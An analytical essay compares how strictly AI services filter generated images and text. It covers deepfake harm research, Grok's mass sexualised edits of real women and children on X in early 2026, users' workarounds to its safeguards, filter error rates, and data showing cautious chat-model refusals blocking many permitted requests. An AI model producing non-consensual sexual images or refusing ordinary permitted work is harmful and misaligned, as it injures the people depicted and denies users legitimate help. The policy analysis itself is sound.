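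Nobody knows exactly how many people this affects, and the surveys' questions and samples differ too much to combine their results. In Thorn's survey, 6% said someone had made deepfake nudes of them. Flynn and colleagues cite estimates for adults from 1.8% to 14.1%, and one survey in which 36.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds said someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without consent. In Common Sense Media's survey of 1,314 American teenagers, *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* (2026), 44% had seen sexualised AI imagery, and nearly one in five had made it or knew someone who had. Nearly two-thirds of that last group said the images involved people they knew personally.

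These studies show that the pictures hurt people, but not that they hurt more than text. All 15 targets whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed had experienced deepfake abuse or threats of it, and the study had no comparison group of targets of explicit writing. Someone can also humiliate a classmate with a sexual story or a rumour. Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* points out that a picture, unlike a rumour, can look like evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes a sex worker who had long received hateful replies online and then, in early 2026, began to find vivid fake nudes of herself among them, which she saw as a worrying change.

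It is reasonable to believe that a realistic sexual picture is worse for most people than a sexual paragraph, but the evidence is indirect. Words also cause some of the harm in deepfake abuse. Flynn and colleagues found that anxiety was especially persistent when someone had threatened to make or share a picture, and one woman received threats that someone would come to her workplace and kill her mother.

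### Harm without a further step

A generated sexual picture of a classmate can do harm as soon as the user sends it, which takes a few seconds. A recipe for poison harms nobody until someone follows it, and that person may lack the skill, the ingredients or the nerve. The provider's filter may therefore be the last chance to prevent harm from the picture, whereas other people may still be able to stop a would-be poisoner.

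Flynn and colleagues' interviews with perpetrators support the point about effort. One man found a tool through Google, put in a picture and watched as it "kind of generated itself". Others described acting on impulse or as a joke, and one group hadn't expected the pictures to get back to the woman in them. People like this might have given up if the task had been difficult, so a filter can discourage them even if it won't discourage someone who has planned a crime for months.

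Both text and pictures can do harm directly or only after someone acts on them. A threat, a false accusation or a message urging someone to kill themselves needs no further step once the recipient reads it. A picture does no harm until someone sees it or the target at least learns that it exists, and some pictures, such as a diagram of a weapon, are useless until someone builds what they show.

If a text does harm only when someone acts on it, harm is less likely, but it can be just as severe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 people who obtain a set of dangerous instructions acts on them, and that the result is 100,000 times as bad as one humiliating picture. The expected harm each time someone obtains the instructions is then ten times that of the picture. The instructions would deserve the lower threshold, even though almost everyone who reads them does nothing.

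### What text can do that a picture can't

One can accept that pictures are powerful and still argue against ranking them as more harmful than text. A writer can use text to argue, explain and reply, and chatbots have become very good at this.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. The typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat unrelated to politics. The AI models moved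 them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Among people who initially opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group the human came from. In the last experiment, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

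The AI's advantage came from how much information it could provide. In the first experiment, its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. A single picture can't supply as many facts or answer a viewer's doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test pictures, and their results aren't directly comparable with Wittenberg's, but together the studies suggest that the amount of information and conversation matter more for changing minds than whether people read or watch.

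Persuasion can be put to good use, such as raising money for children. But a fraudster or a propagandist could use the same ability, and a filter might classify each message as harmless.

Emotional harm can build up in the same way. OpenAI's advisers worried that erotic chats would make users dependent on ChatGPT, and the lawsuits over users' deaths also concern what the chatbot wrote. These warnings and allegations are weaker evidence than an experiment, but the harm they describe does not have to appear in any single message. A thousand affectionate replies could each deserve a grade of Safe while their combined effect on a lonely user was serious. Comparing harm per output therefore tends to make text look less harmful, because it compares a whole picture with a small part of a conversation.

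### One scene in six versions

The four claims are easier to judge if the content, such as an explicit scene between two adults, stays the same and only the medium and the people change.

| Medium | Invented adults | A named real adult who hasn't consented |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | No third party to injure | Can humiliate or defame, but readers are less likely to take it as proof |
| Drawing | More vivid than prose, but injures nobody depicted | Sexualises the person's likeness, though nobody mistakes it for a photograph |
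| Photorealistic picture | More vivid, and could pass for a photograph, but of nobody in particular | Vivid, possibly mistaken for a record, injurious even as a known fake, and ready to share |

When the people depicted are invented adults, potential harm gives little reason to filter pictures more strictly than prose. A drawing is more vivid, but the adult who requested it presumably wanted that. A photorealistic image could mislead someone into thinking the scene took place, but this does little damage if the people don't exist. A provider might still block the picture, but its justification would be the risk that a figure accidentally resembles a living person or looks under 18, rather than the scene itself.

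The verdict in every row changes when the subject is a named real adult. Even the prose version deserves some restriction, because a sexual story about a colleague can be harassment. The drawing is probably worse, though the evidence is thin, since Flynn and colleagues studied pictures that were mostly meant to look real. A crude cartoon of a president may also be satire, which would be a reason to allow it. The photorealistic picture is the clearest case for a low threshold, because all four claims apply to it.

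So the harm depends more on whether the scene shows a real person than on whether it is a picture. A rule that allows erotica in any medium but forbids sexual deepfakes, such as OpenAI's in 2025, fits this argument fairly well. The ban on all explicit pictures in OpenAI's planned adult mode goes further than harm to the people depicted can justify. The depicted person's consent would also change the judgment, but a filter that has only a photograph and a request can't confirm it.

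For other kinds of content, there is less reason to consider images more harmful than text, and for some there is reason to consider text more harmful. Dangerous instructions usually work better as text, and when they appear in an image, the harm still comes from the information. Long conversations help with fraud and political persuasion, though a fake photograph can help with either. Encouragement to self-harm can be at least as dangerous in a chat that responds to the user's state of mind as in an image. Hateful material can be vicious in either medium, and an image containing a swastika may be part of a history lesson rather than hateful.

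Almost the only reason to grade pictures of violence between invented characters more strictly than text is that pictures are more vivid. That may be a good reason to keep a realistic murder scene away from children or people who haven't asked for it, but it is a weak reason to refuse an adult novelist an illustration. Microsoft's profanity check on image prompts is the hardest to explain, because a swear word on a generated poster does no more harm than the same word in a chat message.

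## Grok's loosely limited image editing in early 2026

On December 29, 2025, the social network X gave users a one-click way to edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner, xAI. A user could choose a photograph from someone else's post and describe a change in a few words, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. Over roughly the next ten days, many users asked it to put real women in bikinis, and it often did. This is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a mass-market service sets loose limits on images, although it wasn't planned as an experiment and several things changed at once.

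### From launch to partial block

Grok's limits were loose even before this. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, xAI launched Spicy Mode on Grok's website in August 2025 and allowed full nudity there. On X, requests for Grok to undress people in photographs increased throughout December. On December 28, Grok's account apologised for sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16. In another post, it admitted "lapses in safeguards", according to Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). The account belongs to the chatbot, so its posts are weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew.

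Use surged on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and January 8, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), X limited image generation to paying users, who could still use it to undress people in images. AI Forensics found that accounts with X's paid verification made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", according to Claims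 Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a Reuters report. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The editing block covered only X, and Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the research organisation Centre for Information Resilience, reports that the website required no login, payment card or proof of age in January. One of the organisation's staff uploaded a childhood photograph of themselves, and Grok put the child in a bikini. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, making it far more explicit than the pictures on X.

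Reuters tested Grok again in early February and found that it still sexualised pictures of people, even when users warned that the subjects hadn't consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform.

### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made on X between December 29 and January 8. With the help of an AI tool, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Applying these shares to all 4.6 million images gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok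 flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is about 190 sexualised images a minute.

These totals are less exact than they look. With a sample this large, sampling error would rarely move the 65% by more than a percentage point. But the figure for children is based on only 101 pictures, so sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Labelling errors would add to that uncertainty, and it is harder to judge whether someone looks under 18 than whether they are wearing a bikini.

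Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7. One AI model picked out images containing women, a second judged whether those images were sexual, and people checked some of the results. The article links to OpenAI's guide to its moderation tool, so the second model was probably the kind of classifier that companies use as a filter. Their deliberately conservative estimate was that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

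| | CCDH | The New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29 to January 8 | December 31 to January 8 | December 25 to January 1 |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What it counted | People in sexual positions or revealing clothing, or sexual fluids | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million | None |

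CCDH's broad definition of "sexualised" included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It could therefore cover Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, the bikini picture that a user made from a child's "before-school selfie", and pictures of women wearing only dental floss or transparent tape. The number of images of each kind can't be worked out from the total.

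CCDH also didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't tell whether an image was an edited photograph of a real person or one Grok had generated from a written description. Nor could it tell whether a real person had agreed to the edit. The three million figure is therefore not a count of non-consensual intimate images. AI Forensics offers some indirect evidence on consent, finding that 95% of posts addressed to Grok were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that users mostly weren't asking for pictures of themselves. But some of those replies may have been jokes between friends, and others may have had nothing to do with sex.

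Other estimates vary widely. The AI-detection company Copyleaks conservatively estimated one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on December 31, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. TechSpot reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh judged 85% of Grok's images to be sexualised. Copyleaks counted only non-consensual images in one stream of posts, while CCDH counted every sexualised image, whether or not anyone had objected to it. The true number of non-consensual images is probably between these two estimates, but no published count of them is reliable.

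### Did Grok add to the abuse or only make it visible?

A defender of loose limits could point out that people who wanted fake nudes could already get them. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh, AlgorithmWatch's head of tech research, argues that the problem on X goes much further than Grok and quotes a post asking whether readers had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. If everyone who used Grok would otherwise have used another tool, a stricter filter would have changed the source of the pictures but not their number.

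The volume of images makes this unlikely. Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough because such videos differ from pictures of women in swimwear, but even the lower estimate for Grok is about forty times the forum's video count and covers only nine days. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, said that earlier "nudifying" tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

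Publishing every result probably also increased demand, because it showed other users what to ask for. CIR collected more than 1,600 image requests from one hour on January 7 and found repeated or near-identical wording in over half of them, which suggests users were copying one another. Because the results were public, someone could also make a picture of a woman and harass her with it in one step, by replying to her post. But Musk's post probably attracted many more users, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase came from ease of use and how much from publicity.

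CIR also notes far less visible abuse of ChatGPT and Google's image model, Nano Banana, and takes this as a sign that even basic safeguards work. But those services don't automatically post images on a social network, so any abuse would be harder to see.

The best evidence that filters help is what happened when X tightened them. About half of the images in AI Forensics' first sample showed people in minimal attire, but by January 13 and 14 the share had fallen below 10%. The paywall had also changed who was using the feature, and some people may have moved to Grok's app or website, so the fall on X may overstate the overall decline. Still, the drop was large and came less than a week after X introduced the paywall.

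### Which limit was missing

X could have blocked these pictures by lowering the threshold for sexual content, but this would have blocked swimwear advertisements too, because many of the bikini pictures would probably count as Low on Microsoft's severity scale. A severity score also doesn't show whether the person in a picture agreed to it.

A better filter would check the request and the uploaded photograph together, as OpenAI's input monitor does. X's January 14 block was closer to this approach because it covered edits of real people and left other sexual content alone. A simpler filter that checked only the prompt might also have helped. CIR argues that X could have blocked the repeated phrases with little effect on other users. But CIR found its requests by searching for keywords, so its sample probably makes them look more uniform than they were. On January 9, CIR's analysts took 15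 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material.

Deleting pictures after they were posted was a poor substitute for blocking them. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, reported that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X on January 15. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could open the picture.

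X blocked generated pictures "where it's illegal", so what some users could make depended on local law. A picture hurts a woman just as much if its maker lives somewhere that allows it, but xAI's legal risk depends on where the maker lives. This fits the idea that a company sets its filtering threshold partly by what it could lose itself.

The episode is much weaker evidence that images need stricter limits than text, because xAI didn't loosen a comparable text feature. For a fair comparison, xAI would have had to let users ask Grok for a sexual story about any stranger on X and have Grok publish it under the stranger's post. That might also have led to a lot of abuse, although fewer people would probably have read the stories than looked at the pictures.

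### xAI's position and the cases against it

xAI has mostly blamed users. In early January, an X spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and now calls itself SpaceXSI. In November, it said that offenders had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. It added that it had acted promptly and that Grok's protections are designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people.

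AI Forensics disputes the claim about circumvention, at least for X, where it found that simple, direct prompts were enough. The workarounds CIR documented show that some users did evade the safeguards, but they don't explain the many ordinary bikini requests. In July, xAI went further and sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that plaintiffs in other lawsuits were arguing at the same time that xAI itself was responsible.

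Governments reacted within days. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by January 12, and authorities in France and California opened investigations. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* also lists Britain, India, Japan and the Philippines among the countries that investigated, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok. Data protection regulators in Ireland and Britain are investigating whether Grok used people's personal data lawfully.

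Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. In February, it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, so the investigation covers images on X but not those that people make privately on Grok's website. On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had found a weakness, unrelated to the Grok reports, in how X kept children away from pornography, and X had fixed it. Ofcom had not issued provisional findings by then and promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

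The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's image tools. On December 3, with the case still undecided, Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One had called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The EU's new ban on AI undressing tools took effect the same week.

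Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX companies on November 23, alleging that they misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). The courts have not yet ruled on either case.

Jess Asato, a Labour MP who had criticised Musk and Grok, is suing at the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. Users had made sexualised images of her, including a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for ...". SpaceXSI replied in a defence dated October 29 that it had removed the video and other images that broke its terms. It argues that the remaining images can't breach her privacy because reasonable people would recognise them as fictitious, and that it didn't decide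 what users typed.

Asato replies that the company is taking incompatible positions. She says it admits rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls. If so, the rewriting did the opposite of Azure's. She wants damages and a court order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok making manipulated images of her, which SpaceXSI says she isn't entitled to. By granting such an order, a judge would in effect set the image limit for one person's likeness.

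## How often the filters for text and images are wrong

A company can defend stricter image filters without claiming that images do more harm, but it would have to show that software judges images less reliably than text, and that a less reliable filter needs a wider margin for error and so a lower threshold for blocking. No published test settles whether image filters make more errors than text filters, and a higher error rate does not always justify a lower threshold.

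### Why a less accurate filter doesn't need a lower threshold

Under the cost rule, the threshold depends only on how bad a miss is compared with a wrong block. Suppose a miss is four times as bad, so the service blocks anything whose probability of violation is above 0.20. Its classifier can't tell much about 200 pictures and gives each a probability of 0.15. The service shows all 200 because they fall below the threshold. If the scores are calibrated, 30 of them break the policy.

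Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would stop 30 violations but block 170 innocent pictures. If a wrong block counts as one unit of loss and a miss as four, the company would avoid 120 units of loss and take on 170, so its total loss would rise by 50.

If the classifier had given 200 pictures a score of 0.25 instead, the service would have blocked all of them, including 150 innocent ones, and that would also have been the right decision. A less accurate classifier gives more pictures uncertain scores on both sides of the threshold, so the service blocks more innocent pictures and allows more harmful ones.

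Inaccuracy can even lead to less blocking. Where violations are rare, a classifier that has learned nothing useful gives every picture the average probability of a violation, say 0.005. Even a service with a threshold as low as 0.05 would then block nothing. Blocking nothing would be right, because the only alternative would be to block everything.

Error can still make a filter stricter in practice. If the classifier's scores run too low, the company may lower the threshold, though this only corrects the scale. A company may also aim for the same recall in both media, say catching 95% of violations, and a weaker image classifier needs a lower threshold to reach it. The company then accepts more wrong blocks per violation caught in images than in text. That makes sense only if missing a violation is worse in images, so the argument from error depends on images causing more harm or legal exposure.

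The better response to an inaccurate filter is to gather more information, for example from a second filter that checks something the first one can't.

### OpenAI's tests of its image filters

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0, published in April, gives the most detailed public figures on how well safety layers work together. The company ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce pictures that violate its policy. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and by the consensus of those judgments, 685 pictures, or 22%, broke the policy.

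On its own, the prompt layer caught 77.2% of those 685 violating pictures, and the image layer caught 87.3%. At least one of the two caught 96.1%, leaving 27 that a user would have seen. If the layers' mistakes had been completely independent, the combined figure would have been about 97.1%, only one percentage point higher, so the prompt and the picture evidently give the filters largely separate evidence.

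The filters caught a smaller share of violating images in thinking mode, where the model reasons about a request before generating an image. This mode produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect enough. Of 6,944 images, 464 (6.7%) broke the policy. The prompt layer caught 47.8% of these, the image layer caught 76.9%, and the two together caught 87.5%.

OpenAI says this mode produces fewer bad pictures because it was trained to make violating requests safe. OpenAI doesn't explain the lower recall, but the same training may be responsible. If the model has already made the blatant requests harmless, the violations that remain are probably subtler and harder to catch.

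Users would have been about equally safe in both modes. Violating pictures that got past both layers made up 0.87% of all pictures in normal mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. Recall alone is a poor measure of a service's safety because it doesn't account for how many violations reach the filter.

The prompts were adversarial, so the 22% doesn't measure how often ordinary users get a violating picture, as OpenAI points out. The figures also leave out innocent pictures that the filters would have blocked. OpenAI reports a "safe output" rate of 99.1%, but a filter that blocked every picture would score 100%. Because the grader is an AI system, it can overlook violations, and any that the filters also overlook aren't counted as misses.

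In September, OpenAI published results by category for Images 2.5. The table gives the results for Sunburst, one of the two versions it tested. Each row adds up to roughly 100%.

| Category of adversarial prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
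| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

Almost nine in ten sexual prompts were blocked, while in every other category most prompts produced a harmless picture. Yet the filters let through a smaller share of violating pictures for sexual prompts than for prompts in general. If filter errors were the reason for strictness, one would expect the most blocking for wrongdoing prompts, where the filters let through the largest share, 2.86%.

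This is only suggestive, because the sexual filter's strictness may be the reason it lets so little through. OpenAI's "blocked" column also includes every prompt that the filters stopped, some of which might have led to harmless pictures, so the 89.1% doesn't measure recall.

The samples are also small. The percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts, so 0.52% would be one picture and the 2.07% that Images 2.0 scored in the same test would be four. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in any category between the old and new models in the share of violating pictures shown. It also warns that its automated labels may contain errors.

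### Whether image filters err more than text filters

A fair comparison would test a company's text filter and image filter under the same policy and on equivalent material. Testers might take a few hundred scenes, some explicit and some merely romantic, present each in both prose and a picture, and have people judge whether each version breaks the policy. They could then compare how often each filter misses a violation or blocks acceptable material. There is no published test of this kind.

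OpenAI's own figures for text can't be compared directly with those for images. In *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, OpenAI tested a family of text classifiers by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the right label for every policy. That is a much harder test than catching a violating picture through any one of several rules, and it measures accuracy rather than recall.

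Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a fair comparison in *Omni-UBench*. They tested 15 models that can screen text, images and audio, most of which also handle video. Some were general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and others were guard models, which developers build to classify harmful content. All used the same list of risk categories.

Average recall was 0.86 for harmful requests sent as text alone and 0.89 for those sent as images alone. Eleven of the 15 models caught a larger share of the image requests, two caught a smaller share and two did equally well on both. The argument from error depends on filters missing more of the image requests, but on average they missed slightly fewer. Average recall for video was much lower, at 0.42, so a company could more plausibly claim that its video filters are unreliable.

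False alarm rates were also similar for text and pictures, except in two weak models. On average, the models correctly passed 90% of harmless text questions and 83% of harmless questions about pictures. But the two weak models, both small, passed only 7% of the picture questions. The other 13 passed about 94% of the text questions and 95% of the picture questions.

Wang and colleagues tested what users send to a model, not the pictures it generates. A harmful image in such a test may be a photograph of typed instructions, and recognising those is a different skill from judging whether a nude figure looks 17. The harmless questions for text and images also came from different collections. Wang and colleagues found no sign that images are generally harder to classify, but they didn't test the judgments that matter most for image generation.

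Tests show that filters have more trouble with combinations of text and images than with either medium alone. When a safe sentence and a safe picture had a harmful meaning only together, average recall fell to 0.39. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a family of guard models that apply a single set of safety rules to text, images, video and audio. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the larger OmniGuard model caught 86% of harmful text requests and 93% of harmful image requests, but only 44% of harmful requests that combined the two. Average recall was similarly low for encoded text, at 0.41, and for encoded text inside an image, at 0.43.

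Other work on guard models scores text and images on separate benchmarks. *SingGuard* (2026) tests image safety and text safety separately. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares text-only guards separately from guards that also read images, and leaves cells in its results table blank where the scores wouldn't be comparable.

Subtracting an image score from a text score on such benchmarks would be misleading because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. In *Omni-UBench*, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 across five text collections. The average on one of the image collections was 0.72, worse than most of the text scores but better than the lowest.

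A guard may also score low on images because developers built it to check conversations, even if images aren't inherently harder to judge. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an F1 of 83.8% for its own guard across three benchmarks with images. Two rivals, Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron, did worse on tests with images alone, which the paper attributes to their focus on the safety of conversations.

Outsiders also have trouble testing commercial filters. According to *Poly-Guard* (2025), Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock don't give customers an explicit score for how likely content is to be unsafe. Researchers can see whether a filter blocked an item but not how close the decision was, so they can't easily tell a weaker classifier from a lower threshold.

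One study of whole services, *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), found more failures with images than with text. It tested models that can produce both. GPT-5 gave harmful output for 26.4% of requests for a picture and 6.2% of requests for text. For Gemini 2.5, the figures were 44.0% and 36.4%. Harmful output was more common still when the models were asked to edit an uploaded picture, at 29.0% for GPT-5 and 51.6% for Gemini.

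This isn't a like-for-like comparison either, because the text and image requests had different targets and categories, and the researchers used separate Gemini models for text and images. They also recorded whether each refusal came from the model or from a separate system. GPT-5 usually wrote its own refusals of text requests, but a separate system blocked every image request that either service declined.

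This suggests that part of the gap lies outside the classifiers. A text model can recognise a harmful request and answer it differently, while an image generator without that ability depends entirely on its filters. Training the generator to avoid harmful pictures, as OpenAI did with thinking mode, would address this without requiring a lower threshold. Lee and colleagues also found the services fairly robust against sexual requests and weaker on violence, so their results do little to explain why companies are strictest about sex.

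### Mistakes that companies choose to make

Some errors in image filters occur because companies design the filters to be cautious. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, it didn't let users edit photographs of children. It built a classifier to sort uploaded pictures by whether they showed a photorealistic child, only photorealistic adults, or no photorealistic person. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company tuned the classifier to label borderline cases as children.

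On a test set of almost 4,000 images, the classifier had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.80 for photorealistic children. The set had 1,113 images of such children, so the classifier caught about 1,080 and wrongly labeled about 270 other images the same way.

OpenAI's classifier labelled only 77.6% of the 919 photorealistic adults correctly. It recognised 99% of all photorealistic people as photorealistic, so it must have labelled most of the remaining adults as children. About one in five adults would therefore have been unable to edit their own photograph. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier might flag younger-looking adults as children and said it was committed to improving it.

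Here the strictness causes many of the errors. OpenAI could have refused fewer edits of adults' photographs by accepting more edits of children's, but chose not to. The filter also has to estimate a person's age, which a text filter can often avoid because a novelist can state that a character is 30. A photograph has no such label, and even a careful person may not be able to tell 17 from 19.

A better classifier makes such choices easier. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a new classifier for child sexual abuse material and offered it free to vetted organisations. OpenAI estimated that, on images uploaded by users, it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026).

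For example, suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 200 abusive images, so its precision would rise from 20% to 38%. It would raise fewer false alarms without missing more abuse, which no change to the old tool's threshold could have achieved.

Early users of the classifier measured different things, so their results can't be combined. The image-generation company fal said its reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The safety company SafetyKit tested the classifier and found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

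Averages can also hide large differences between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. If the test images resemble those the filter meets in practice, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

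Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of the missed images but bring back many of the false alarms that the new classifier removed. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement, though they praise it for publishing the figures. Other classifier developers publish nothing comparable, so nobody can tell whether their tools do better.

### The price of catching the last few violations

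Even when missing a violation is much worse than blocking acceptable content, making a filter stricter eventually stops being worthwhile. A large service with few violations can reach that point sooner than the filter's error rates suggest.

A hypothetical service receives one million image requests, of which 5,000 (0.5%) break its policy. The company can choose between two filter settings.

| | Moderate setting | Strict setting | Difference |
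|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| Share of innocent requests blocked | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| Violations caught | 4,750 | 4,950 | 200 |
| Innocent requests blocked | 9,950 | 49,750 | 39,800 |
| Precision | 32% | 9% | −23 points |

The stricter setting raises both the share of violations caught and the share of innocent requests wrongly blocked by four percentage points. Because there are 199 innocent requests for every violating one, the service wrongly blocks 39,800 more requests to catch 200 more violations.

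Of the extra 40,000 blocked requests, 0.5% contain violations, the same rate as in the traffic as a whole, so the classifier did no better than random selection in choosing them. This stops 199 acceptable requests for every violation, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 199 times as bad as a wrong block.

A company might well accept the extra wrong blocks from a strict filter in order to stop photorealistic sexual pictures of a real classmate. Those extra blocks would be hard to defend for a painted nude or a couple kissing, since they fall on people with ordinary requests and a miss does little harm. A company that applies the strict setting to all sexual pictures makes the extra wrong blocks in both cases.

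Adversarial tests contain a much higher proportion of violations than ordinary use, which makes a filter's precision look better. At the proportion in OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, even the strict setting would have a precision of about 85%, compared with 9% on the invented service.

### How often the filters block harmless requests

OpenAI measured over-blocking when it launched image generation in GPT-4o. It compared its system with and without refusals by the chat model, the language model that reads a request before passing it on. The other filters stayed on in both cases. OpenAI tracked how often the system avoided producing output that broke the policy and how often it did not refuse a request that the policy allowed.

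| Source of the prompts | Chat model's refusals | Avoided violating output | Avoided wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers trying to break the rules | Off | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| | On | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Automated attacks | Off | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| | On | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | Off | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| | On | 0.932 | 0.993 |

With the outside testers' prompts, adding the chat model's refusals cut the share of violating output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the share of wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. The tradeoff was worse with the automated attacks, where violating output fell by less than one percentage point and wrongful refusals rose by almost seven.

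Real-world prompts produced far fewer wrongful refusals. The share rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%, probably because most ordinary requests are far from the policy's limits. That increase would still mean 3,000 more wrongful refusals per million acceptable requests. People who write horror stories or paint nudes would be refused more often than people who ask for birthday cards.

The chat model refuses before any image is generated, so these extra mistakes came from how it interpreted the request. Much of the over-blocking that users blame on an image filter may therefore come from a language model that is too cautious about wording.

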